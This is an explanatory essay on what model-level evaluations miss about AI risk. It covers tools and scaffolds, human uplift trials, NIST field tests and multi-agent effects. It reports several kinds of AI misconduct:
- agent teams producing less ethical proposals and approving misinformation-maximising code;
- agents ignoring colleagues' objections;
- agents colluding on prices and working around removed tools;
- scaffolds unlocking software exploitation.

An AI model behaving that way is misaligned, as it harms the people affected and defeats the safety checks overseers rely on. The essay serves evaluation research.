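# Risks beyond the AI model: what the evaluations proposed by Shevlane et al. (2023) cannot show, and how researchers study it

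## What Shevlane et al. said model evaluation leaves out

In model evaluation, researchers give an artificial intelligence (AI) model tasks or questions, observe what it does, and infer what it can do and how it tends to behave. The model is the trained network alone. Most people use a model only as part of an AI system, which also includes the model's instructions, the tools it can call, the filters that screen its output, and any other surrounding software. Companies test models before release, and regulators increasingly rely on the results. But how much harm a model eventually does also depends on who uses it, what they connect it to, which other AI systems it interacts with, and how well society copes with its effects.

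### The proposal

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed using model evaluations to guard against the worst outcomes. The twenty-one authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness, toxic language and reciting copyrighted text. Very few tests looked for harm on the scale the paper calls "extreme": tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or an upheaval such as a war between states.

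Shevlane et al. proposed two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model is able to do something that could cause extreme harm. The paper lists nine such capabilities, including cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring weapons and spreading beyond the developer's control. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it.

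The results feed into a risk assessment, which informs decisions. Worrying results are a reason to delay a training run if they come from a smaller or earlier model, or to pause it if they come midway. Before release, the developer uses the results to decide whether to deploy the model and with what guardrails. A model with dangerous capabilities also needs tighter security, such as strict limits on its network access.

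Shevlane et al. suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that it is misused or misaligned. This is sensible caution, since evaluators don't have to guess who might misuse the model. But whether a capability is sufficient also depends on the target's defences, and one that is enough against a poorly defended target may fail against a well-defended one. Shevlane et al. also noted that a model need not supply every ingredient itself, because the user can provide a missing skill, hire people who have it, or get it from another AI system. So a model that doesn't show a dangerous capability in testing can still contribute to serious harm.

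### The limitation

Shevlane and colleagues put this problem at the top of their list of limitations, under the heading "Factors beyond the AI system". The entry is very short. "Risks will depend on how an AI system interacts with a complex world", they wrote, and then gave two examples. A model might use other models released in the future as tools, and so gain capabilities. Or human civilisation might turn out less resilient to powerful AI than people had anticipated. (The authors announced "five limitations" and listed six. The other five are unforeseen pathways to harm, model properties that are hard to detect, capabilities that emerge only at larger scale, an underdeveloped ecosystem of outside evaluators, and too much trust in the results.)

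The examples undermine an evaluation in different ways. Suppose that evaluators find in March that a model can plan a cyberattack but cannot write the code to carry it out. In September another company releases a model that writes such code well, and the March model can call it over an ordinary internet connection. Nothing inside the March model has changed, and the March result is still a correct description of it, but the result no longer describes the danger. (Once somebody connects the newer model, it is part of the AI system. It lay beyond the system only on the day of the test.)

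Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, and it matters when evaluators decide which scores are worrying. An attack on a hospital's computers causes an afternoon of disruption if the staff can restore everything from backups, but may cost lives if they can't. The model's score is the same in both cases, so anyone who declares it acceptable has assumed, usually without checking, something about how well the hospital can recover.

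This limitation differs from most of the others on the list. Better tests may find a capability hidden in a model, but no test of the model can measure a tool that nobody has built yet or the state of a hospital's backups.

### Users, other agents and structural risk

The entry on the limitation mentions neither users nor groups of interacting AI systems. Shevlane et al. discuss both in other passages, where they also propose partial remedies.

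Shevlane et al. (2023) list qualities that a good set of evaluations should have. Developers often combine a model with external tools, other models, or classifiers that filter its output, and Shevlane et al. wanted evaluators to study models both with and without these additions. People now call testing a model together with its additions system-level evaluation. It covers some of the factors outside the model, but only those that exist at the time of the test.

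In their discussion of deployment, Shevlane et al. argued that nobody can fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complex environment, because users might find new applications or new ways of prompting it, and because it might operate in a "dynamic, multi-agent environment". An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, and in a multi-agent environment the agents' actions affect one another. A developer may also change the model after release, by training it further or giving it more tools. Shevlane et al. therefore proposed that developers release models gradually, monitor inputs and outputs, collect incident reports, design new evaluations around what they find, and be ready to restrict or withdraw a model at any time. They called the ideal "continuous deployment review". It addresses much of the problem of users but does less for resilience, because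 a developer who monitors its own model's inputs and outputs sees little of what happens to everyone else.

Shevlane et al. (2023) also put structural risks out of scope, citing a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe for the concept. These risks depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with larger social, political and economic forces, so model evaluation "sheds less light" on them. In an accompanying blog post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) likewise warned that evaluations could miss some risks because they depend too heavily on factors external to the model.

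The exclusion of structural risks is separate from the limitation, which also applies to misuse and misalignment, the risks that the evaluations are supposed to catch. For example, the 2023 proposal covers the risk of a terrorist group misusing a model, but how much damage the group does still depends on the tools it can find and on how well its targets recover.

Structural risks are also harder to separate from misuse and accidents than the exclusion suggests. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper on trade-offs in AI safety, criticises sorting risks into misuse and accidents because structural conditions shape both. It gives the example of a race between developers, where social measures that slow the race may lower the chance of both an AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. Shevlane and colleagues had noticed that their own proposal could worsen such a race, because a developer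 that learns from shared evaluation results that it is falling behind may spend less time on safety to catch up.

Google DeepMind again left out structural risks in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which defines them more narrowly as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to respond. Its examples include AI companions that distract people from other relationships and AI-generated information that makes it hard to know what to trust. The paper's stated reason for leaving these risks out is that no single technical fix is likely to exist and that what counts as a solution may need political debate. That seems a fair division of labour, but it leaves others to measure these risks.

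### Three layers of evaluation

Five months after the extreme-risks paper, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-layer evaluation framework in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. "Sociotechnical" means that the evaluation covers the people who use a system and the institutions around it as well as the technology. The researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, had also co-written the earlier paper.

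The idea comes from system safety, a branch of safety engineering. Older methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes. Engineers worked out how each component or step could fail in isolation, then added up these assessments to judge the safety of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, argued that this approach fails where software and people interact freely, because the combination can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. A capability test is a component test in this sense. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a compatible lesson from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, where safety metrics have to apply to real-world performance.

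Each layer of the framework adds context:

- Capability evaluation targets the AI system and its technical parts, including training data and filters.
- Human interaction evaluation targets people as they use the system, and needs human participants.
- Systemic impact evaluation targets society, the economy and the natural environment, where some effects appear only once very many people use the system.

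The authors stressed that the boundaries between the layers are gradual and that the layers need not come in order. They gave developers the main responsibility for capability tests and the companies that build applications the main responsibility for human interaction. They assigned much of the work on systemic impact to governments and other third parties.

Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system produces false statements, for instance by checking its output against Wikipedia or using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. But falsehood is a poor measure of harm. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but will mislead nobody, while a realistic picture of an event that never happened may mislead many people. Evaluators can score realism too, but whether a viewer believes a picture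 depends partly on the viewer.

At the human interaction layer, researchers run experiments to test whether people can tell synthetic content from real content, and whether exposure to synthetic content changes their beliefs. Such studies can also show when safeguards backfire. Weidinger and colleagues cited evidence that labelling some content as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content. A developer who tested only the labels' accuracy would miss this effect.

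At the systemic layer, the concern is public trust and the quality of shared information, which depend on factors such as news reporting norms and competent fact-checkers. Researchers can track trust in the media across a population or estimate how much synthetic content is in circulation. Researchers in one study compared activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system, to see whether people were contributing less to a public resource.

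A case from May 2023 involves all three layers. An AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as fact, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that a model can make such an image, but could not have predicted that newsrooms would believe it or that traders would act on the news.

The framework also applies to the dangers in the 2023 proposal. For hazardous biological information, Weidinger and colleagues suggested testing whether a model will output it, then how hard it is for people to use it maliciously, then how a resulting biological agent might spread. These layers cover users and include a place where resilience could be assessed, but the framework has no separate layer for interactions between AI systems. Adding layers also doesn't solve the problem of timing, because systemic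 effects can be measured directly only after a system is released. Before then, evaluators must rely on forecasts, pilot studies and comparisons with older technologies.

### What evaluators have measured

Weidinger and colleagues also counted the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of these evaluations addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) then searched systematically for work published between January 2018 and December 15, 2023, and found the same pattern across more than 200 evaluations. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were relatively more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for harms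 to human autonomy. They suggested that capability evaluations predominate partly because anyone can query a commercial model through its public interface.

These figures are now three years old, and they count each evaluation once, whether it is a large labour-market study or a small list of test questions. They are good evidence of where researchers put their effort in 2023, but we can infer little from them about how well anyone understood a given risk.

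*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a successor, but it studies how thoroughly evaluations of social impact are reported. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. It also drew on interviews with ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers. Annotators scored the reporting on seven kinds of social impact from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand and interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

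Part of that difference probably follows from the design. A developer's report received a zero for every subject it skipped, whereas a third-party study entered the sample because it had evaluated something. The share of release reports with no evaluation at all does not have this problem:

| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation, of 186 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% |
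| Financial costs | 53.8% |
| Environmental costs and emissions | 58.6% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% |
| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 91.9% |

Some of these gaps are hard to close because, for example, good methods for measuring privacy risk are scarce. Others look like choices. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the samples were small, at four and eleven models. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics, or are required by regulation.

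The study cannot show whether evaluations at the outer two layers have become more common since 2023. Reuel and colleagues covered only models, not "AI systems", their term for models in a particular application. They excluded evaluations of effects on people and society, as well as safety tests in areas such as biosecurity. They also scored how fully a report described its evaluations, not whether the evaluations were sound. They did find that developers often publish nothing even on matters within their own control, which gives little reason to expect them to publish much about effects further from the model.

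In 2026, researchers were still criticising safety evaluations for overlooking the social setting. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of standardised safety tests, concludes that partly for this reason the tests are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a deployment is safe. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives a more specific reason to doubt capability scores, because models with comparable scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes for different users. In several widely reported cases, harm built up over many conversations, and no single response would have revealed it.

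## Testing a model with its tools and its users

Tools are the easiest outside factor to test, because an evaluator can attach them to a model and run the same tasks again. The software around a model, which developers call a scaffold or harness, gives the model instructions, stores notes for it to reread, runs the code it writes, and sometimes hands part of a job to another model. This lets the model do more without changing the trained network. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can write a short program to do them, and one that loses track of a long task can check its notes. Sometimes better instructions are enough. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better.

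### What tools do to a test result

A model's harness and tools can change its score greatly. One test of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, consists of 100 tasks involving real PDF documents. The blogger thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model passed 29.8% of them on the standard test, 72.7% with an internal harness, and 87.6% with tools for running Python code. An evaluator who saw only the first number would conclude that the model usually fails at this kind of work.

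Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison on a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points, the largest gap in the experiment. Before seeing the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Instead, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, so evaluators can't count on scaffolds mattering less as models improve.

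Adding a part to an agent's harness can lower its performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment that tested the parts of one harness separately. Tools raised the agent's score by 3.3 points and long-term memory by 5.6, but a new set of standing instructions lowered it by 2.3. Removing a tool also may not remove the ability it supports. In cybersecurity tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), agents that lost their usual tools did only slightly worse, because they generally found simple workarounds.

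A model's success on a test is stronger evidence about its capabilities than its failure. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, since nobody can show that the evaluators got the best possible performance out of it. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in its first published test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Once that scaffold existed, the 5% result understated what an attacker could do with the model.

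Even a lower bound holds only for the best setup the evaluators tried. *DCAS* (2026) examined models that developers had trained further for coding work, usually inside one particular scaffold, and every one of them did worse in at least one other scaffold. Someone who uses such a model with software it wasn't trained with may get worse results than the published score.

Alignment evaluations have the same problem, because a model tested without its tools can look safer than it is with them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models' safety scores with and without each of three scaffolds. One scaffold, which splits a task into pieces and then combines the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Part of the drop occurred because the scaffold changed the format of the questions partway through, and format alone can shift safety scores by 5 to 20 points.

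More capable agents are not reliably safer. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models as agents in simulated offices. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17% of tasks in Anthropic's coding harness without extra instructions, and 63% in a different harness with full scaffolding. That was the highest success rate of the six models, but Opus also tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, at 23%. GPT-5.4 completed 53% of tasks with an unsafe-action rate of 7%. Across the six models, the rate of unsafe actions did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so an evaluator could have learned little about safety from task success alone.

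### Safety margins and repeat tests

Developers know that tools will improve after a test, so some of them leave a margin. Suppose that a developer worries about a model that could carry out an entire cyberattack alone. Its evaluators look for an easier skill that they expect to appear first. If the model lacks the easier skill, the developer assumes that it can keep scaling up its models until the next scheduled test. If the model has it, the developer adds protections before going further. Barnett and Thiergart call the distance between the two skills a "safety buffer". They found that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks discussed the idea explicitly, and that OpenAI's framework and a later Anthropic version depended on it implicitly. (These were the frameworks as they stood in 2024.)

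The margin works only if the easier skill comes first and the gap is wide enough. Barnett and Thiergart doubt both assumptions. One improvement in scaffolding could give a model the dangerous capability at the same time as the easier skill meant to warn of it, leaving no time to respond. A jump from 5% to 71% would exceed most margins a developer could plausibly have chosen.

Repeat testing covers some of the remaining risk. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers evaluate any potentially risky update, such as wider access to tools, before launching it, and repeat the whole review for a heavily changed model. But these rules don't prompt a new test when an outsider publishes a better scaffold, because the developer hasn't launched anything. Retesting older models on a fixed schedule, with the best scaffolds then available, would catch more of these changes.

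### Measuring uplift

Testing a model with its tools is not enough, because in most misuse scenarios a person does part of the work. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is the success rate of people with the AI system minus the success rate of people without it. The people without it should still have whatever they would otherwise use, such as a search engine.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a written test on engine repair. Researchers then ask 200 beginners to repair a real engine, and give the model to half of them. If 40 of the 100 beginners without the model succeed and 45 of the 100 with it succeed, the uplift is 45% − 40% = 5 percentage points. A second model answers only 30% of the questions but clearly explains the one step where beginners get stuck. With its help, 70 of 100 beginners succeed, so the uplift is 30 percentage points. The second model helps beginners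 more despite its lower score, so the written test is a poor guide to the models' practical effect in this example.

For rare but catastrophic acts, the ratio between the success rates with and without AI matters as well as the difference. If AI help raised attackers' chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 (invented numbers again), the uplift would be 0.2 percentage points, but three times as many attacks would succeed.

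### Trials with beginners, clinicians and students

The largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory found no significant gain. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks relevant to biosecurity, and the judges did not know which group each sample came from.

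In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the group without it. The uplift was therefore about −1.4 percentage points, but this rests on only four successes against five. Other results suggested some benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have slightly hindered participants or helped them a lot.

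The same models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much of the skill is easier to copy from a demonstration than from text. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

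The trial can't rule out a worrying effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models date from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the result is better evidence that there is a gap between written tests and practice than of how wide it is today.

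*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a much larger trial with trained professionals. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to use an electronic medical record with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group.

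After statistical adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no sign that the assistant harmed patients. Treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty, so even excellent advice could have prevented few failures, and a two-week follow-up would miss slower effects. The trial supports only the conclusion that giving this assistant to already competent clinicians did not measurably change their patients' outcomes over two weeks.

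Other trials have found large uplift. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed a set of cases, and those with AI named the right disease 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the control group. In one case, 85.3% of the AI group and nobody in the control group named the right disease. Naming a disease from a case description is close to what a model does in an exam, so a student can use the model's answer almost directly. Treating a patient or working at a laboratory bench involves many other steps that can go wrong. This suggests that a model-only test predicts uplift best when the person has little to do except pass on the model's answer.

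Measuring uplift also doesn't show what happens to people who rely on AI for years. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents help with office work. About a fifth of the risks in their collection involved workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the agent. Workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but the harms are imagined, so their frequency in the collection doesn't show how often they occur. The scenarios do point to an effect that an eight-week trial is unlikely to detect.

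### NIST's three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to directly compare tests with and without people. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme evaluates the same application at three levels, described in the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024). Model testing uses scripted prompts to check that the application works as its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make its safeguards fail. In field testing, people use it for ordinary purposes and then answer questions about the experience.

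The pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) used harmless stand-ins for real dangers. An assistant that must discuss a television series without revealing later episodes stood in for one that must withhold hazardous biological information. A meal planner stood in for systems that serve some groups of people worse than others, and a travel planner for systems that confidently state falsehoods. Five organisations submitted seven applications.

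*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of them, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and expert annotation of 196 sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application fails to do its job reliably. Some questions differ between levels, because field testing adds users' opinions and extra items such as irrelevant content. The last column below therefore averages only the five expert-annotated questions used in both model testing and field testing, calculated from the detailed scores in NIST's full report (2025).

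| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, shared questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The travel planner and the television guide looked safer in model testing than in field testing, while the meal planner looked much riskier. The differences have the same direction on the shared questions, although the gap for the television guide shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6. Greenberg and colleagues suggested several explanations for the meal planner's result: users may have missed faults that the experts spotted, the model may have handled scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts may not have resembled what people actually ask.

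These numbers are too rough to show how far model tests mislead in general. The scripted test of the television guide consisted of three questions, all about *Friends*. NIST had not yet worked out how to express the uncertainty in the scores, and it warned against comparing applications. Field testers reported whether they were likely to cook the meal or take the trip, not whether they did, so even the field test did not measure consequences.

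In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning similar evaluations. It may never publish the results from another part of the programme. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes that part, a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make leading AI systems misbehave, and reports that NIST had not released the findings.

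### Does safety belong to the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, just as a real colleague's email might. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer who wanted a model never to write phishing emails would have to stop it from writing emails at all. An attacker can also divide a harmful project among several models so that each receives only a harmless part.

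Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that most defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They would still test models, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this testing, since a developer gains little from discovering misuse that it can't prevent.

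They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. In a correction, they added intimate images, where a model can't tell whether the subject has consented. By their argument the model lacks the context it needs, but they accept that refusing to make any such images is still worthwhile. This is a large concession, because it means blanket refusal can be justified even when the model lacks context, depending on how much harm it prevents and how many legitimate users it turns away. Refusing to write ordinary emails would be absurd, while refusing to give detailed help with a weapon may turn away few legitimate users. The best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding software or the institution that the attacker is targeting.

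The biology trial's results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. In 2024 they argued that information was not the hard part of making a biological weapon, and a year later researchers measured little benefit to beginners from using unrestricted models. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and it tested beginners, who are least able to use the information a model provides.

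In Anthropic's releases of June 2026, the risk depends on both the model and how it is deployed. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two models share the same base model. Fable 5 has conservative safeguards and is available to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes it as a model "that we've made safe for general use". Mythos 5 lacks some of those restrictions, in areas such as cybersecurity, and is available only to a small group of partners. The two products therefore carry different risks, and much of the difference comes from the safeguards and the choice of customers. But Anthropic took these precautions because of what the model can do, and a weaker model would not have needed them.

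The safeguards also complicate the tests. Fable 5 refuses some requests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted those substitute answers, and dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures. Both rankings are valid, but only the first describes the whole product a customer gets, because the second leaves out the older model's answers.

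The phishing argument is strongest for a chatbot that writes one email with no other context. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has most of the context the chatbot lacked, so training it to refuse is more useful. Model-level measures also matter more once somebody has a copy of the model, because that person can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Further training may also remove the refusals, leaving only the target's own defences as protection.

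## Risks that appear when AI agents interact

Companies now give single jobs to teams of agents, and agents that work for different people trade in the same markets or edit the same software. Each agent's behavior depends partly on what the others do, so a developer can test every agent separately and still not know how the group will behave.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

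Miscoordination happens when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate. For example, two driverless cars from different makers heading towards each other both need to avoid a crash, but they will crash if one maker's cars always swerve left and the other's always swerve right.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get their own jobs through a shared system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

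Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when AI agents working for rival sellers keep prices high. Cooperation is therefore hard to score, because an agent that easily reaches agreements is safer in a shared queue but more dangerous in a market, where it could collude.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Four matter most for evaluation because each can make a group of agents behave in ways that tests of its individual members would not predict.

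- **Network effects.** A small change in the agents or their connections can greatly change what the group does. Errors spread from one agent to the next, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies that overlook the same faults, all three miss 10%.
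- **Selection pressures.** Training and customers' choices favour some behaviour over other behaviour. If agents that bluff make more money, businesses will keep those agents, whatever the average model did in testing.
- **Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops. If one seller's agent always charges 5% more than its rival did, and the rival always matches it, the price doubles in about fifteen rounds. Either rule looks harmless alone.
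- **Emergent agency.** A group may have capabilities or goals that none of its members has.

The other three are information asymmetries, problems of commitment and trust, and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents.

Some evidence supports the worry about copies. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on building a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The evidence on emergent capabilities is less clear. In a search for software flaws, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the coordinated group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code both groups searched, they found flaws at a similar rate for the effort spent. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, though, so the separate agents' results would have been a poor guide to what the group could find.

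### When a team behaves worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of individual agents and groups. The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the behaviour the model's developer had specified.

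In ten tasks, the agents had to write a consulting proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One task was to advise a regional bank on how to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending that led to a $335 million settlement. The team's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced one proposal. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate the discussion itself. An AI grader then scored each proposal for business value and for "ethics", meaning adherence to Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave.

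The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which the false ones tended to attract more views. The other decided, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers needed no grader for these tasks because they could run the programs and count the false articles recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

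With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. After the researchers removed the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 78% of the original. On a proposal for increasing painkiller sales, for instance, the single agent averaged 5.16 and the team 3.42.

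Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts, the first of which was the division of labour. When a manager split the task into pieces, any constraint it didn't write into a piece tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those preparing financial projections or searching the web did not. This also affected the product. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams mostly relied on the model alone.

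The second cause was that objections had little effect. In the consulting teams, other agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although its own program was more balanced. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

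### Does a better model close the gap?

To find out, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and fitted this equation to scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × (team × newer model)

"Team" equals 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer model" equals 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. So β₁ is the difference between a team and a single agent with Opus 4.1, and β₃ is how much the upgrade changes that difference. With Opus 4.5, the difference is β₁ + β₃. β₂ is the effect of the upgrade on a single agent.

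For ethics on the consulting tasks, that is −0.483 + 0.438 = −0.045, so the gap almost closed. On the news task, β₃ was zero, meaning the upgrade raised the ethics scores of the single agent and the team by the same 0.213, and the gap stayed at −0.142. The upgraded news team scored higher than the older single agent, but testing the new model alone would still have overstated how ethically the team behaved.

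| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

Each figure is the team's score minus the single agent's. Where the ethics gap closed, the team also lost most of its business advantage, which was the reason for using a team.

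Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini did not follow instructions, such as the format for emails, reliably enough to work well in a team. OpenAI's models were not trained on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published specification, and again found differences in only some scenarios. This is a weak test because it isn't known whether OpenAI trains its models to that specification.

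The AI grader may exaggerate the gap between teams and single agents, but human raters found a gap too. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the grader gave 0.42 and 0.85. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only moderate (0.57), and the raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics. The software results don't depend on anyone's opinion, and the gaps there were much smaller.

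### Making someone responsible

Several of the same researchers looked for a remedy in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They reused the tasks with five Claude models, up to the much more capable Mythos Preview. Each software team had one project manager and eight programmers, and the researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

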